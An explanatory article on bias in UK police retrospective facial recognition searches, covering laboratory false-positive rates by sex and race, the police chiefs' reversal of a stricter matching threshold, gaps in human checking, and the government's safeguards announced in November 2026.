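Press reports and critics often quote the 9.9% false positive rate for Black women. This rate applies at a threshold of 0.8 and comes from photographs of 60 Black women. Its standard error is 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate under the same conditions is probably between 5% and 15%. The claim that Black women get "almost 100 times" as many false positives as white women is much less exact. The 0.1% rate for white women represents about one false match in roughly 800 searches, so one more would roughly halve the ratio and one fewer would leave it undefined. The difference between Black and white people is still far too large to be due to chance.

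The figure is the share of searches for a Black woman with no image in the database that return at least one other person. It does not mean that police misidentify one Black woman in ten. The person at risk from a false match is the one whose custody image the software returns, not the woman in the probe image, though the two usually belong to the same demographic group.

The share of matches that are wrong depends on how often the wanted person is in the database, so it can differ from the 9.9% figure. If police search for 1,000 Black women and 500 are in the database, the software finds nearly all of them and returns false candidates in about 50 of the other 500 searches. If only 50 are in the database, it finds about 50 and returns false candidates in about 94 of the other 950 searches, so roughly two thirds of the searches that produce a result lead to the wrong person.

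The rate in police work could also be higher or lower. The real database has about 100 times as many images as the test database, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. If each comparison had the same independent risk of a false match, ten times as many images of Black women would raise the rate from 9.9% to 1 − 0.901¹⁰, or 65%. The real database also has a different mix of people, and the photographs police submit are often worse than the volunteers', which changes the scores.

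Above all, the rate depends on the threshold, which the Home Office and police chiefs have refused to disclose. The Home Office's *Summary* reports that, at the police's setting, the software finds a person who is in the database in "over 99%" of searches. In the laboratory's table, this is true only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where the rate for Black women was 9.9% or more. If the police's setting is in this range, the "limited set of circumstances" in which the *Summary* says the bias arises includes ordinary police searches.

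The laboratory also estimated who would appear as the top false candidate if the probe images had the same demographic mix as police arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of these candidates, although they account for about 1% of arrests. White men would make up 29%, although they account for 69% of arrests. The estimate still assumes a reference database with equal numbers from each group, so the figures would differ in practice.

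### Who knew, and when

Officials had doubts about the face search long before these tests. It became part of the database in 2013 or 2014, depending on the account. In 2017 Paul Wiles, then the government's biometrics commissioner, warned that the uneven quality of custody images could lead to "false intelligence or wrongful allegations", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*.

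Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, made much of what followed public. A new version of the software arrived in 2021. In 2022, Home Office tests found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. The Home Office commissioned the laboratory's independent tests in winter 2023, while it was also working to increase the number of searches.

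Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the laboratory had found more incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The public did not learn this at the time. In 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and to run one before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Forces had made more than 250,000 searches the year before.

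The laboratory's final report dates from April 2025 and the version for publication from October, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Home Office published the report on 4 December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had heard about the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

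Some of the elected officials who oversee police forces also expressed concern. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues wrote of "a concerning in-built bias". Police chiefs had learned of the bias about 15 months earlier.

### The stricter threshold and its reversal

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, at first ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. According to council documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

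The reversal seems well established. Wilding and Boffey quote the documents, including the judgement that the change had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and the Home Office's reply to them did not dispute the reversal. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a seller of face-comparison software that cites the inspectorate. Such a high share would be surprising if the stricter threshold were still in force. The Home Office's *Summary*, published a week before the investigation, lists new training reminders among the police's responses to the tests but leaves out the threshold.

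The council knew about the bias and had a setting that reduced it, but gave that setting up because of its drawbacks.

The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many correct identifications the police lost, because a potential match is any candidate above the threshold, right or wrong. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. The much steeper fall in police work could mean that many of the lost candidates were the wrong people. It could also mean that blurred or badly angled pictures give low scores even when the match is right, in which case the stricter threshold removed many correct matches. The police could have tested these explanations by following up a sample of the lost candidates and counting how many were the right person.

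A threshold of 0.85 might also have been a possible compromise. At that setting, the software still found 97.4% of the people in the laboratory's database, and the false-positive rate for Black women was 1.2%. The laboratory warns that a threshold may need adjusting for image quality, so this one might have worked less well on real cases.

### The people who were supposed to check

The police and the Home Office have defended the lenient threshold partly by arguing that people check every result. A match counts as "intelligence", a lead to investigate, rather than evidence. The operator and the investigating officer must both compare the faces, and the officer must find other support for the match before acting on it. If these checks always worked, a false match would waste some police time but do little harm to the person in the custody image.

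In November 2026 the inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and that some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on one. In a small number of cases, officers relied on a match so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays these findings from the Guardian's account of the inspection. The inspectors also found that users had submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, and that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

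In accepting the bias, the chiefs therefore relied on checks by people, some of whom did not know they had to make them. An investigator who thinks the software identifies people will see little reason to look for an alibi. Comparing the faces again may not help much, because the software selected the candidate from millions of people for looking like the suspect. Evidence from outside the picture, such as where the candidate was at the time, is a more independent check.

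According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. That is reassuring only if forces would have noticed and recorded such arrests. CaraComp lists missing records among the inspectorate's findings, and someone police question because of a false match may never learn why they became a suspect. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the data regulator found better compliance in live facial recognition than in retrospective searches, and asked for clearer records and better training.

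### Arguments for and against continued use

The best argument for continuing the searches is that they identify people whom police otherwise would not, including suspects, missing people and the dead. Correct matches rose sevenfold after the 2021 upgrade, which suggests that the benefit is substantial, and switching the system off would leave some victims' cases without a suspect. The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that officers take no further action until trained staff have carefully reviewed the results.

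The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) cites 173 arrests during a trial of live cameras in Croydon, in south London, and a 10.5% fall in crime there. Those results don't show how many crimes the database searches help solve, or how many more they help solve at a lenient threshold than at a strict one.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London force's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". He considers convenience a weak reason to override fundamental rights, and adds that false matches waste police time. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch argues that treating matches as evidence makes police much more likely to arrest innocent people for crimes in towns they have never visited.

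Critics also object to the database itself. It includes people who have never been convicted, and according to Computer Weekly, a former biometrics commissioner estimated in 2023 that police were "probably" holding several million of its images unlawfully. Only people in the database can be wrongly returned as possible matches, yet they benefit no more from the searches than anyone else.

Newer software might have reduced the bias without losing the police any leads. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that version 5.5 dates from 2020 and that Cognitec had reached version 5.9 by the time the tests came out. Comparing the two versions on the same photographs would show whether upgrading would have helped.

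### The safeguards of November 2026

On 4 November 2026, about a week before the inspectorate's findings appeared, the government announced new rules for police use of facial recognition:

- An independent watchdog will oversee the police and can seek a court injunction to stop a force that does not comply from using the technology.
- Independent testers will have to check the technology for bias by age, sex and race.
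- A new law will require police use to be proportionate and based on intelligence.
- A legal code of practice will set standards for all forces.

The Home Office says the third rule limits use to places where officers believe wanted people could be, which fits live cameras better than searches of old pictures. Parliament still has to pass the legislation. William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) who would decide whether a particular use is acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise.

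Compulsory testing would inform the people who need the results only if the results reached them. The laboratory had already tested the Cognitec software, and police chiefs had the findings for more than a year before the public did. If forces had to publish their threshold and the error rates for each group at that threshold, outsiders could judge whether they had chosen it well.

The government is also replacing the software. In December 2025 the Home Office expected the new algorithm to be in use in 2026; it now says that forces can introduce it from 2027. It calls the algorithm "without bias", though it earlier said only that the police can use it "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The old software also had such a setting for false matches, since the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.85. The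 police had complained that a stricter threshold gave them too few leads. If the new algorithm also returns fewer candidates at its fairest setting, forces will again have to choose between a fairer setting and more leads.
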